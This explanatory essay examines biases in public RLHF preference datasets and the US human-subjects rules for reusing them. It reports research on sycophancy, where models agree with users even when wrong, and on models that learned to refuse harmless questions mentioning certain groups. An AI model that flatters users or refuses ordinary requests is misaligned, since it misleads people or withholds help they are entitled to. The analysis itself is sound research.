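Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate, and it is often explained as something models learn from human annotators. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested this explanation on 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. The researchers used GPT-4 to describe the responses in terms of 24 features, including explicit and implicit agreement with the user, and estimated how each feature affected which response was chosen. They warned that the effects of the two kinds of agreement were hard to separate, so the individual estimates for them might be unreliable.

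A response should agree with the user when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore considered whether the user's claim was valid. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. An AI grader assigned each claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, and scored each response from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit validation.

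| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Preferred response agrees less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People slightly preferred the more agreeable response. Excluding ties, it won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

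The gap varied so much by dataset and type of claim that the averages are less informative than the details. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, mostly because people liked correct answers. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena visitors who were wrong about a quarrel seem to have liked being told they were right. HH-RLHF's annotators were playing a user and perhaps had less at stake. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

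These figures depend on an AI grader. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on whether a response agreed inappropriately in 92% of 299 test items, and matched an expert panel in 93% of 99 others. Two other AI graders found gaps in the same direction. Community Alignment, which comes out best, is Meta's own dataset, and Smitha Milli worked on both papers.

A model could learn to flatter even from data in which agreement was usually deserved, so "people like flattery" is too simple an account of these datasets. If most users in the training pairs are right, the response that agrees with them will usually be preferred, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may then learn to agree with everyone.

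### Length and formatting

Researchers know more about length and formatting biases than about most others because words and bullet points are easy to count. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses in HH-RLHF. Polite phrases were about equally common in chosen and rejected responses, so politeness made hardly any difference.

Formatting can have a larger effect. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on each of seven datasets to find how paired responses regularly differ, and had a language model describe each difference. They estimated how much each difference changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. In Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised that chance by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead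 of bullet points lowered it by 48 points.

A preference for formatted responses might be a bias or just a taste for text that is easy to scan. *compar:IA* (2026), written by the makers of the French government's chatbot arena, warns that some visitors may vote on length, tone or layout without reading both responses carefully. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared formatted and plain versions of 30 responses and chose the formatted one in 57% of their verdicts, but 60 verdicts are too few to distinguish that from an even split.

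Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated such features by rewriting responses to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like while trying to keep everything else the same. They then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The choices of reward models and AI judges differed from the human majority's in 39% of cases. For lists, reward models' choices differed from people's only about 15% of the time, so people do seem to like lists. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

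They traced part of this to the reward models' training data, a collection called Skywork. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. They describe this as the preference of human annotators, but AI models supplied about 83% of the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who built the collection, list the source of every label in *Skywork-Reward*.

Biases that all annotators share are the hardest to notice because they make the labels look consistent, as when everyone favours the longer response. Researchers can measure length in any dataset, but gender and race biases can be harder to test. *BA-DPO* (2026), a study of whether DPO picks up shared biases, could not test for them in real annotators' choices because its researchers knew of no public dataset with identified annotators and responses that carry markers of gender or race.

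### Mistakes and differences of opinion

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhang from the one behind Community Alignment) examined whether annotators disagree because one of them made a mistake. It used two datasets that kept every annotator's answer. MultiPref has four judgements on each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, has three to five on each of about 12,000. Annotators preferred opposite responses, at least one of them strongly, in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

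The researchers read samples of these pairs and worked out why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems or stories | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

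One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response took 356 words and the other 53, so sensible people could easily differ over which was better. Even in the last row, the annotators may not have been careless, since a factual error in a response can be hard to spot, or matter more to one reader than to another. However, the researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators, and they agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6).

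There is a little evidence on annotator carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to study how annotators read, and found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more.

Hiring experts doesn't eliminate disagreement. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts disagreed with each other half the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups still gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

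Surprisingly, the six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order with either group's labels. Jha attributes this partly to luck, since the ranking had a 28% chance of changing. By the same calculation, a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance. Rankings also average over thousands of pairs, so many differences cancel out. Jha expects the differences to affect reward models more, because they learn from individual pairs, but didn't test this.

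When annotators split evenly between A and B, they may be firmly divided or they may each be wavering. The Bradley-Terry formula treats these cases alike, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that an ordinary file of anonymous choices is not enough to tell them apart. Nor can we rule out that nobody had a preference and the form required a choice.

Asking the same people again would separate settled opinions from wavering. If everyone wavers, one person's two answers will differ half the time, just as two people's answers do. If opinions are settled, the same person never changes. Saravanan and colleagues show that

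D(different people) − D(same person) = τ / 2

where each D is the chance that two answers disagree. To get τ, count A as +1 and B as −1, take each person's average answer, and find the variance of those averages across people. In the settled case τ is 1 and the difference is one half. In the wavering case both are 0. The formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so it would fail if annotators remembered what they had said. Finding the people with no preference takes a "no preference" button, which HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3-Preference didn't offer.

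Datasets also contradict each other. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred in Reddit and Arena data, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A response loses 31 points in Arena for refusing the user's request, while in HH-RLHF it loses 14 for going along with a violent or illegal one. A developer who combines Arena and HH-RLHF is therefore training a model on conflicting preferences.

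### What random mistakes do to the reward

Genuine slips do happen, and their effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, but carelessness flips a quarter of the labels at random. The dataset will record A as the winner in

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

of cases. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. The true gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and the gap in the data is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The reward model still ranks A above B, but by less than half the proper margin, and RLHF will push the model towards A correspondingly less.

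Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels shrinks the log-odds gap between two responses without reversing it, but a shared bias can reverse it. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a short response, A, if they read both, but a quarter of annotators don't read and pick the longer one, B. A then wins 45% of the time (0.75 × 0.6), and the gap goes from 0.41 in favour of A to 0.20 in favour of B. Collecting more labels in the same way would increase confidence in the wrong answer.

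### Test prompts in the training data

Public data used to train a reward model can also overlap with the public benchmark used to test it. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. Its maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork collection might overlap with the benchmark. A script that looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words found matches in other popular datasets too.

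| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

Preference 700K is itself a mixture that includes HH-RLHF, SHP and PKU-SafeRLHF.

Benchmark test prompts can end up in a preference dataset without anyone cheating. RewardBench took some of its prompts from sources that had drawn on common training datasets, so those prompts were already circulating. Most of the matches between Skywork and RewardBench came from a subset of Skywork in which a Llama model wrote the prompts as well as the responses. The RewardBench team suspects that the test prompts were in Llama's training data and that the model reproduced them.

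With the cleaned data, the average score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller Skywork reward model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one, although cleaning would be expected to lower the scores. Pairs with matching prompts can have different responses or preferences, and Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the pairs they removed favoured responses that RewardBench counts as worse. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated these scores, but they were still wary of high scores in general. After more filtering, their best model reached 96.8, and they did not release it, partly because they couldn't tell whether it had improved or had merely been fitted to the test.

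### What audits can tell us about current models

An audit is useful to anyone about to train on a public dataset. Movva and colleagues identified Arena pairs in which voters had rejected a refusal in favour of an unsafe response, and reversed the labels on 1,000 of them. They then trained a small reward model on each version of the data. Accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with the changed ones, compared with 25% for random guessing, and other scores held steady. The original model scored far below chance because it had learned the voters' preference for unsafe responses over refusals.

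An audit reveals much less about the leading commercial models, because their preference data is private. The models that became more cautious in responding to the words "African American" were small, old and trained on little besides HH-RLHF. They show how that dataset can affect a model, but a large model with many further rounds of training may behave quite differently.

It is just as risky to blame the preference data for a fault in a current model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The models' training hadn't changed, so nobody could have found that cause by reading preference pairs.

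## Does reusing existing judgements count as research on human subjects?

Under US rules, training a model on a downloaded file of anonymous preference pairs is usually not research on human subjects, because the researcher has no contact with the annotators and can't tell who they are. Authors tend to argue instead that the data are public, but public availability matters at a later step of the legal test and leads to a different result.

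### The test, in order

The Common Rule is the policy that US federal agencies share for protecting people in research. The agencies first published it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. HHS, the Department of Health and Human Services, has an Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) that interprets the rule. In guidance from 2018, the office recommends always asking three questions in the same order:

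1. Is the activity research? If not, the rule doesn't apply.
2. Does it involve human subjects? If not, the rule doesn't apply.
3. Is it exempt? If so, most of the rule's requirements fall away, though a few may remain.

Research means "a systematic investigation" that is designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Alignment papers easily meet this definition. Some people have argued that gathering data only to train or test an algorithm isn't research, because the result is a tool. SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS on research protections, accepted this argument only for an algorithm that nobody will apply beyond the original dataset (*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, 2022). A reward model is meant to score responses outside the original dataset, so by this reasoning building one is research, much as developing a diagnostic test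 is.

A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does at least one of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it (the interaction clause);
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information (the identifiability clause).

Interaction includes any communication between researcher and subject, so posting a task on Mechanical Turk and receiving the answers counts as interaction. Intervention means a physical procedure, such as drawing blood, or a change to someone's surroundings for the research.

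"Private" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers behaviour where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, and information that they gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to become public, such as a medical record. Private information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is, or if the person's identity is attached to it.

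Many datasets replace names with codes. HHS does not count coded information as identifiable if the researcher can't readily identify the person from the code, for example because whoever holds the key has agreed never to release it.

Someone who only reuses a dataset doesn't meet the interaction clause, because other people did the interacting, so the result depends on the identifiability clause. If the researcher can't readily identify anyone, the study has no human subjects and the test ends at the second question.

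### "No human subjects" and "exempt" are different results

An exempt study does have human subjects, but it falls into a category that the rule frees from most requirements. The category for reused data is 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), which the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* reproduces in full. It covers secondary research with identifiable private information that meets any one of four criteria. Two of them concern health records and government data. The two that matter for preference datasets are:

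- the information is publicly available; or
- the researcher records it in such a way that nobody can readily identify the subjects, doesn't contact them and won't re-identify them.

The exemption for public data applies to research that uses identifiable private information. A study of anonymous pairs doesn't need it, since that study has no human subjects. It is therefore a mistake to write "we used public data, therefore there were no human subjects", because public availability can make a study exempt but doesn't determine whether it has subjects. The conclusion is often true anyway, because most preference datasets are both public and anonymous, but it would be false for a public file that contains names, if the information was private in the first place.

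Information can be both private and publicly available when people hand it over expecting it to stay confidential and somebody later publishes it. SACHRP noted this ambiguity in an earlier version of its advice, which HHS has also published. The University of Pittsburgh counts data as "publicly available" if anyone can get it without special permission, even if they have to buy it or accept an agreement first. On that reading, a dataset behind a click-through licence qualifies, but one that its owners release only to approved researchers probably doesn't.

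According to the University of Arizona's *Exempt Research* (2020), a guide for its own researchers, an exempt project "IS human research", and investigators can't decide for themselves that a project is exempt. A change of plan can also end an exemption. For example, a researcher who decides halfway through to contact the people in a non-public dataset no longer meets the requirement to record information anonymously.

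### Who may decide

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) states that an IRB must certify that a study is exempt. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), another paper on the ethics of crowdsourcing, states that only an IRB grants exemptions, although it also quotes a professional association that allows an official named by the institution to do so.

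The federal position is looser. HHS explains in its answers to common questions about exemptions that the regulations don't specify who decides whether a study is exempt. No one besides the investigator has to be involved, but the decision must be correct. OHRP has long recommended that investigators not decide alone, because they have an interest in the answer. But it would accept, for example, a yes-or-no checklist that a researcher fills in, files with the university and acts on the same day.

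Those answers may still be current, even though they cite section numbers from before the 2017 revision. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the agencies had proposed to prescribe how institutions make exemption decisions but left that requirement out of the final rule.

In practice, the binding answer is usually in a university's own policy. HHS told institutions in a 1995 letter that they may review exempt research but may not create new exemptions. The letter's advice on exemptions remains in effect. At Ohio State University, a decision on exempt status typically takes about three weeks.

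HHS also recommends that investigators not decide by themselves that a study of coded data has no human subjects. PRISM and Community Alignment both carry codes for individual annotators, so a paper that uses either dataset would ideally cite a decision made by someone other than the investigators. Few ethics statements in alignment papers mention one.

### Information from a worker and information about a worker

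The interaction clause still matters for reuse, because it applies to the people who collected the data. Later papers sometimes rely on the original study's approval, as *SpeechDx* did, but there may be none if the original team didn't need it.

Whether that team needed it depends on the words "about whom" in the definition. Kaushik and colleagues argue that information can come *from* a crowdworker without being *about* the crowdworker. In one of their clear cases of human-subjects research, one group of workers read a passage and wrote questions about it for 15 cents each. A second group had to write questions that an AI model would get wrong, and earned another 15 cents for each success. The researchers compared the two groups' questions, so they were studying how the workers behaved under different conditions.

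At the other end, workers mark the nouns and verbs in a text, and researchers train a model on the labels. The researchers interact with the workers and use what they provide, but the labels are about the text rather than the workers. Kaushik and colleagues think these workers are assistants to the research team, not human subjects.

One argument that crowdworkers who annotate data aren't research subjects is based on symmetry. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues highlighted the passages in documents that justified a label. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues paid crowdworkers to do the same kind of highlighting. According to the argument, whether annotators count as research subjects should depend on the task and not on who performs it, so either both groups were subjects or neither was. Since nobody thinks Zaidan and colleagues were experimenting on themselves, the argument concludes that the crowdworkers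 weren't subjects either.

One objection is that employees and contractors often have different rights even for identical work. Kaushik and colleagues reply that a contract can change what a person is owed, but it can't turn work into research or the reverse. They add that if giving researchers information that they use makes someone a human subject, then every member of every laboratory is a subject in their colleagues' studies.

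Shmueli and colleagues are less sure that anyone can separate information about the worker from information about the task. A worker who writes a story, labels the emotion in a sentence or decides what counts as hate speech may reveal a mood, a background or a political leaning. Researchers using Mechanical Turk can also see how long each task took, which is plainly information about the worker. If they store the platform's worker IDs, which link to a name, an email address and a bank account, the identifiability clause applies whatever the task was.

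A survey of 6,776 papers at three leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 found that 703 used crowdworkers. Of those, 122 mentioned payment and only 14, or 2%, mentioned IRB review or an exemption.

It is easy to read too much into this figure, because authors may have obtained an exemption without mentioning it and, if Kaushik and colleagues are right, many of the studies needed no review. But the figure does suggest that whether researchers seek review depends a lot on habit. Kaushik and colleagues note that researchers in the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction commonly seek IRB review before they collect anything from annotators.

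Kaushik and colleagues overstate their disagreement with Shmueli and colleagues, whom they present as wanting to treat all crowdworkers as human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues call the workers' status "a gray area" and warn that a blanket rule might have a "chilling effect" on universities, which would put them at a disadvantage to companies. They do go further than Kaushik and colleagues on risk, because they want researchers to consider possible harm to workers whether or not those workers count as human subjects under the rule.

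### Is a preference about the response or about the person?

Marking nouns is an easy case because the right answer doesn't depend on the worker. Preferences are harder because "Response A is better" may describe only the worker's taste, even though it is worded as a statement about response A.

Shmueli and colleagues sorted the crowdsourcing tasks in their papers into labelling, evaluation and production. Evaluation includes rating, ranking and choosing, so preference judgements belong there. It was the largest group, at 43% of tasks. They gave it a medium risk of exposing sensitive information about the worker, above factual labelling and below writing new text. (Annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM did both, since they wrote their own prompts.)

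University policies differ on whether asking people for their opinions counts as human-subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues report that Whittier College's IRB advises that interviews about things, products or policies may not count, and gives the example of asking students about the cafeteria menu. The University of Washington, which Shmueli and colleagues quote, says that questions about what people think of something usually do pertain to the people. Loyola University counts a project if researchers interact with participants and intend to publish the data, whatever the questions are about.

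Suppose a researcher asks 100 people which of two emails to a professor is better. Whittier, Washington and Loyola all use the same federal definition, but they could disagree about whether this study involves human subjects. Whittier might well say it doesn't, since the questions are about emails. Washington would probably say it does, and Loyola certainly would if the researcher planned to publish.

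How researchers handle disagreement between people is a better guide than the wording of the question to whether they are studying the people themselves. When NVIDIA discarded outlying scores from HelpSteer3-Preference, it used its annotators roughly as measuring instruments and treated the outliers as errors. Kirk and colleagues wanted to learn about the differences between PRISM's participants. HH-RLHF is in between, since its annotators applied their own standards but the published file doesn't link any choice to a person.

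This matters for the symmetry argument. If a researcher marks the nouns in a text, the result should be about the same as a crowdworker's. If she rates four chatbots' replies on a question that divides her community, and attaches her age and religion, she has added data about herself. She and a paid participant still belong in the same category, as the argument holds, but now both look like subjects. This is compatible with Kaushik and colleagues' reasoning, since symmetry alone doesn't determine which category is right. The description of annotators as "just extra hands" therefore fits HelpSteer3-Preference reasonably well but PRISM poorly.

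Researchers who reuse preference data should not expect to escape the identifiability clause by arguing that the data are about chatbots. SACHRP advises against asking whether identifiable private information is really "about" the person. In its example, a researcher who collects photographs of faces from websites to study faces in general might claim that the pictures aren't about the individuals in them. SACHRP thinks that the regulations were never meant to raise this question and that asking it would only complicate decisions about exemptions.

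### Applying the test to HH-RLHF and PRISM

| Question | HH-RLHF | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Did the collectors interact with the people? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they study the people? | Mostly no, apart from a demographic survey | Yes |
| Does a later user interact with them? | No | No |
| Could a later user readily identify them? | Very unlikely | Usually not, but the profiles are detailed |
| Likely result for ordinary reuse | No human subjects | No human subjects, or exempt |

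HH-RLHF is the simple case because a researcher who trains a reward model on it has no practical way to find out who made any of the choices. The only complication is that annotators also wrote the prompts and could have included something personal. The study has no human subjects unless the researcher finds such a prompt and can tell who wrote it.

A university that ran Anthropic's project itself, rather than reusing the data, would have interacted with the workers and used their answers. On Kaushik and colleagues' reading, the comparisons would mostly have been information from the workers. The survey of their age and ethnicity would have been information about them, and the university would have needed at least an exemption for the survey.

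A researcher who reuses PRISM sees a code and a profile for each of 1,500 participants. The code can't identify anyone without the key, but the profile might, because HHS also counts information as identifiable if the researcher can readily work out the identity "through some other means". "Readily" is a fairly demanding standard, though, and a researcher who fits a model to all 1,500 people without looking for anyone in particular normally won't meet it.

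Under the guidance on coded data, a researcher who unexpectedly learns who a participant is may from then on be doing research on a human subject. But if the participants knew that Kirk and colleagues would publish their answers, they could hardly have expected those answers to stay private, so the identifiability clause wouldn't apply. Even if the information does count as private, the study would probably be exempt, because anyone can download it.

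Trying to identify the people behind PRISM's codes would be riskier. The criterion for public data doesn't ban re-identification, unlike the criterion for data that the researcher records anonymously. But the identifiability clause also covers a researcher who *generates* identifiable private information. A list matching names to religions and chatbot conversations would be new, so it would be hard to argue that it was publicly available.

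Eldagla and colleagues modelled individual annotators but did nothing of this kind, since they knew the annotators only by codes. Their checklist answer is therefore probably right under the federal test, even though they were studying individual people.

### How two studies can avoid the review that one would need

That result may seem strange, and Kaushik and colleagues think it exposes a loophole. They define a loophole as a way for researchers to avoid oversight without changing anything that they do to the participants. Their main example is a 2019 paper by Geva, Goldberg and Berant on datasets for testing how well models understand language. It came about like this:

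1. Several teams paid crowdworkers to write questions, answers and other short texts. They trained models on the results. The texts came from the workers, but the analysis was about language, so on a narrow reading of "about whom" the workers weren't human subjects.
2. The teams replaced the workers' IDs with anonymous codes and published the datasets.
3. Geva and colleagues downloaded the files and used the codes to study the workers. They tested whether a model trained on one group's writing did well on another group's, and trained a model to predict which worker had written a given text. They never interacted with the workers and couldn't identify them, so this may not have needed review either.
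4. If one of the original teams had run Geva and colleagues' analysis on its own data, it would have obtained information by interaction and analysed it to learn about the workers. That study would have needed to go to an IRB.

The workers would have had the same experience whichever researchers analysed the data. They would have read the same instructions, written the same texts and received the same pay.

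Anonymity does not make up for the missing review, because an IRB considers how researchers treat people as well as what happens to the data. Removing names protects a worker from later exposure, but does nothing about a task that was upsetting or misleading. Kaushik and colleagues mention a study by Xu and colleagues in which workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, much as Anthropic's annotators did for the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues also drew up a classification of offensive language that covered what the workers wrote. With worker codes, someone could use that classification to find out which workers were most likely to use each kind of insult.

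Kaushik and colleagues contrast this with secondary research in medicine, where later researchers usually build on a study that an ethics board approved. The contrast does not apply to PRISM, because an ethics board approved the original study. If nobody reviewed a dataset's original collection, reusing it adds a second unreviewed study.

Kaushik and colleagues also describe a more troubling version, in which a single team does both halves. The team collects data from and about its workers, but analyses only the data from them. It then anonymizes everything and submits a second project to analyse the data about them. Kaushik and colleagues think it is possible that neither project would need approval.

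This loophole looks narrower than they suggest. According to HHS, research on information that investigators obtained by interacting with people involves human subjects, even if the investigators remove every identifier before studying it. HHS reasons that the people who removed the names may still be able to work out whose data they have. A team could call its two projects separate studies, but it would be relying on a technicality that the guidance was written to discourage. Giving the data to friends doesn't work well either. Someone who only supplies coded data isn't conducting the research, but someone who also helps interpret the results or becomes a co-author is.

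Nearly everyone who uses a public preference dataset had no part in creating it. This can leave a gap in ethical oversight even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

The gap also depends on how Kaushik and colleagues read "about whom". Under Loyola's broad policy, the teams in step 1 would have needed review as soon as they interacted with workers and planned to publish, so Geva and colleagues would have been building on reviewed studies. A broad definition closes the gap but sends many harmless labelling jobs to IRBs, while a narrow one leaves a gap that needs a separate fix.

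### Would the remedies work?

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the interaction clause, so that it would cover a researcher who obtains information through interaction and "uses, studies, analyzes, or *releases*" it. A team that planned to publish a dataset would then need IRB approval if others could use the data to ask questions about the workers, even if the data were anonymous. Later users of the dataset wouldn't need approval as long as they didn't try to re-identify anyone.

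It makes sense to review a dataset once, when it is collected. If Ohio State's three weeks are typical and 100 papers reuse a dataset, reviewing every paper would add up to about 300 weeks of waiting, while reviewing the dataset once takes three. The collectors are also the only people who can change the instructions, the pay or the consent form, since these are already settled by the time anyone downloads the file.

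It is hard to decide which datasets "could be used" to ask about workers. Geva and colleagues showed that anonymous codes and some ordinary writing are enough. By that standard, most crowdsourced datasets with worker codes would need approval, including many that nobody will ever use to study workers, and the universities would face the chilling effect that Shmueli and colleagues worry about. Some teams would probably delete the codes to avoid the paperwork. That would give workers a little protection but greatly hinder researchers, who need the codes to tell whether annotators disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent.

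On balance, the amendment still seems worth the delay for preference data, provided that universities handle it with something like OHRP's checklist and save fuller review for tasks that involve abuse, sensitive profiles or deception. Most projects would be delayed once, by a day or a few weeks.

The other remedy is to review linked studies together. Kaushik and colleagues borrow the idea from drug development, where a "portfolio" is a series of trials with common objectives. An IRB would look at everything a group intends to do with its data and decide whether the whole programme is research on human subjects, which would catch a team that splits one study into two.

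Requiring researchers to say in advance what questions they might ask would do much less about public datasets. In machine learning, researchers often choose their questions after the data has been collected. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that researchers consult their IRB as plans change. But a team that releases a dataset can't consult an IRB about other people's plans that it doesn't know about. When Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022, it could not have listed the studies of sycophancy, jokes and bullet points that others would run on the dataset over the next four years.

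Kaushik and colleagues also ask OHRP to publish an open letter or FAQ explaining what "about" means. This would be the easiest step. It wouldn't close the gap, but Whittier and Loyola would at least apply the same definition.

### Where the rule stops

None of these remedies would apply to most of the companies that make preference datasets. The Common Rule covers institutions that take federal research money or have agreed to follow it. According to Shmueli and colleagues, virtually all US universities apply it to all their research on people, regardless of who funds the work. A company that pays its annotators from its own funds ordinarily does not have to follow it. In 2017 the agencies considered extending the rule to clinical trials without federal funding, but decided against it.

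HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3-Preference and Community Alignment all come from companies. They may have reviewed the projects internally, but the rule didn't require it. A university researcher who downloads one of these datasets therefore can't assume, as a medical researcher often can, that an independent board reviewed how the data was collected.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the federal government, has doubts about how well the rule fits AI even where it applies. It concluded in October 2022 that the exemption for public or anonymously recorded information covers much AI research, and that such research is often "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved. Its main complaint is that the exemptions date from a time when researchers analysed one dataset at a time, whereas they can now combine several to infer things that people never disclosed. The committee wondered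 whether this lets researchers study "virtual subjects", who differ from real ones only in that no rules apply to them.

SACHRP was also concerned about harm to groups. IRBs are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's results when deciding whether to approve it, and the committee expects most IRBs to read this rule as excluding harm from profiling or bias. Chehbouni and colleagues' models, for example, learned from HH-RLHF to refuse harmless questions that mentioned certain groups. Anyone harmed by such a chatbot would probably not have been an annotator, so even a full review of the annotators' treatment would not have covered them.

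SACHRP can only advise, and its central questions remain open. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), an April briefing for Congress, still describes research on non-identifiable private information as outside the rule. Its questions for policymakers include whether the rule's protections are sufficient when researchers reuse identifiable private information to develop AI, and whether the rule should apply to such work.

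The briefing also discusses the worry that AI is making it easier to re-identify people. Regulators are supposed to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" every four years for this reason. The test is whether a researcher can *readily* work out who someone is, so a dataset can become identifiable even if its text stays the same. Matching a PRISM profile to a real person might have taken days of searching in 2024. If an AI agent can do it in minutes, a researcher can no longer rely on the answer a university gave two years ago.

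Outside the United States, "exempt" does not have this legal meaning. Ohio State University warns its researchers that exempt status rests on US law and the university's own policy, and that they must find out what other countries require. The principles are similar in most places. Shmueli and colleagues trace them to the Belmont Report, a 1978 US document that called for respect for persons, a favourable balance of benefit and risk, and a fair distribution of both. Many countries modelled their regulations on the American ones but apply and enforce them differently.

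The United Kingdom has no single equivalent of the Common Rule for research outside health and social care. University ethics committees follow their own policies and their funders' conditions, so one university may require a short form for a study of anonymous public data while another requires nothing. The European Union has no general law on ethics review for such research and leaves much of it to member states, institutions and funders. Applicants for its Horizon Europe research grants complete an ethics self-assessment with separate sections for human participants and personal data. The personal data section also covers data that somebody else collected earlier. A team planning to reuse PRISM could therefore truthfully report that it had no human participants and still have to explain how it would use 1,500 people's profiles.

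## Does being public make data fair to use?

The US exemption for public data determines how much review a study needs. It doesn't show that the people whose data is used have no grounds for complaint, though many authors write as if it did. Public availability counts in a study's favour, but how much depends on who made the data public, what the people in it expected, and what the researcher does with it.

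### The case for reuse

Anyone can already download HH-RLHF, so one more researcher training a reward model on it doesn't expose the annotators to anything new. The sociologist Jason Kaufman used the same argument in 2008 to defend a dataset of students' Facebook profiles. Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, quotes Kaufman's question about hackers who might want the information: "Couldn't they do this just as easily via Facebook itself?"

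Publishing a dataset also lets people catch mistakes in it. If Anthropic had not published the file, Chehbouni and colleagues could not have shown that 44% of the "harmless" responses they sampled were harmful.

Asking people for permission is also difficult. In *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) consider this problem for arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. Contacting the researchers behind hundreds of thousands of papers is hardly feasible, and many wouldn't answer. Asking is even harder with anonymous preference data, because a researcher would first have to find out who the annotators were, and that search would intrude on them more than the study would.

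A strict consent rule can protect the wrong people. In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, Metcalf and Crawford (2016) recall an objection social scientists raised in 1979, that researchers could hardly study racial discrimination in housing if they needed every landlord's consent.

According to Data & Society's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data* (2015), the US National Academies proposed in 2014 that research on existing data should fall outside the human-subjects rules if anyone could get the data, the researchers had no contact with the people in it, and those people had no reasonable belief that it revealed their private behaviour. The last condition means that availability alone isn't enough. Data & Society objected that the proposal would remove any formal requirement for somebody to check that this condition was met.

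### Why critics reject "already public"

The most influential alternative comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from. Each setting has norms about what people may ask or reveal and who may pass it on to whom. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may describe a patient's symptoms to a colleague to get help with a diagnosis, but may not give the patient's name. On this view, sorting information into "public" and "private" is too crude, because a remark that suits a forum for new parents may be out of place in an employer's file, even if the employer could have read the forum.

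The Facebook dataset that Kaufman defended is a good test of the two positions. His team downloaded the profiles of nearly all 1,640 first-year students at one college and added their housing records. The college, Facebook and an ethics board gave permission, but nobody asked the students. In September 2008 the team released the first year of data, with names removed, to applicants who agreed not to re-identify anyone.

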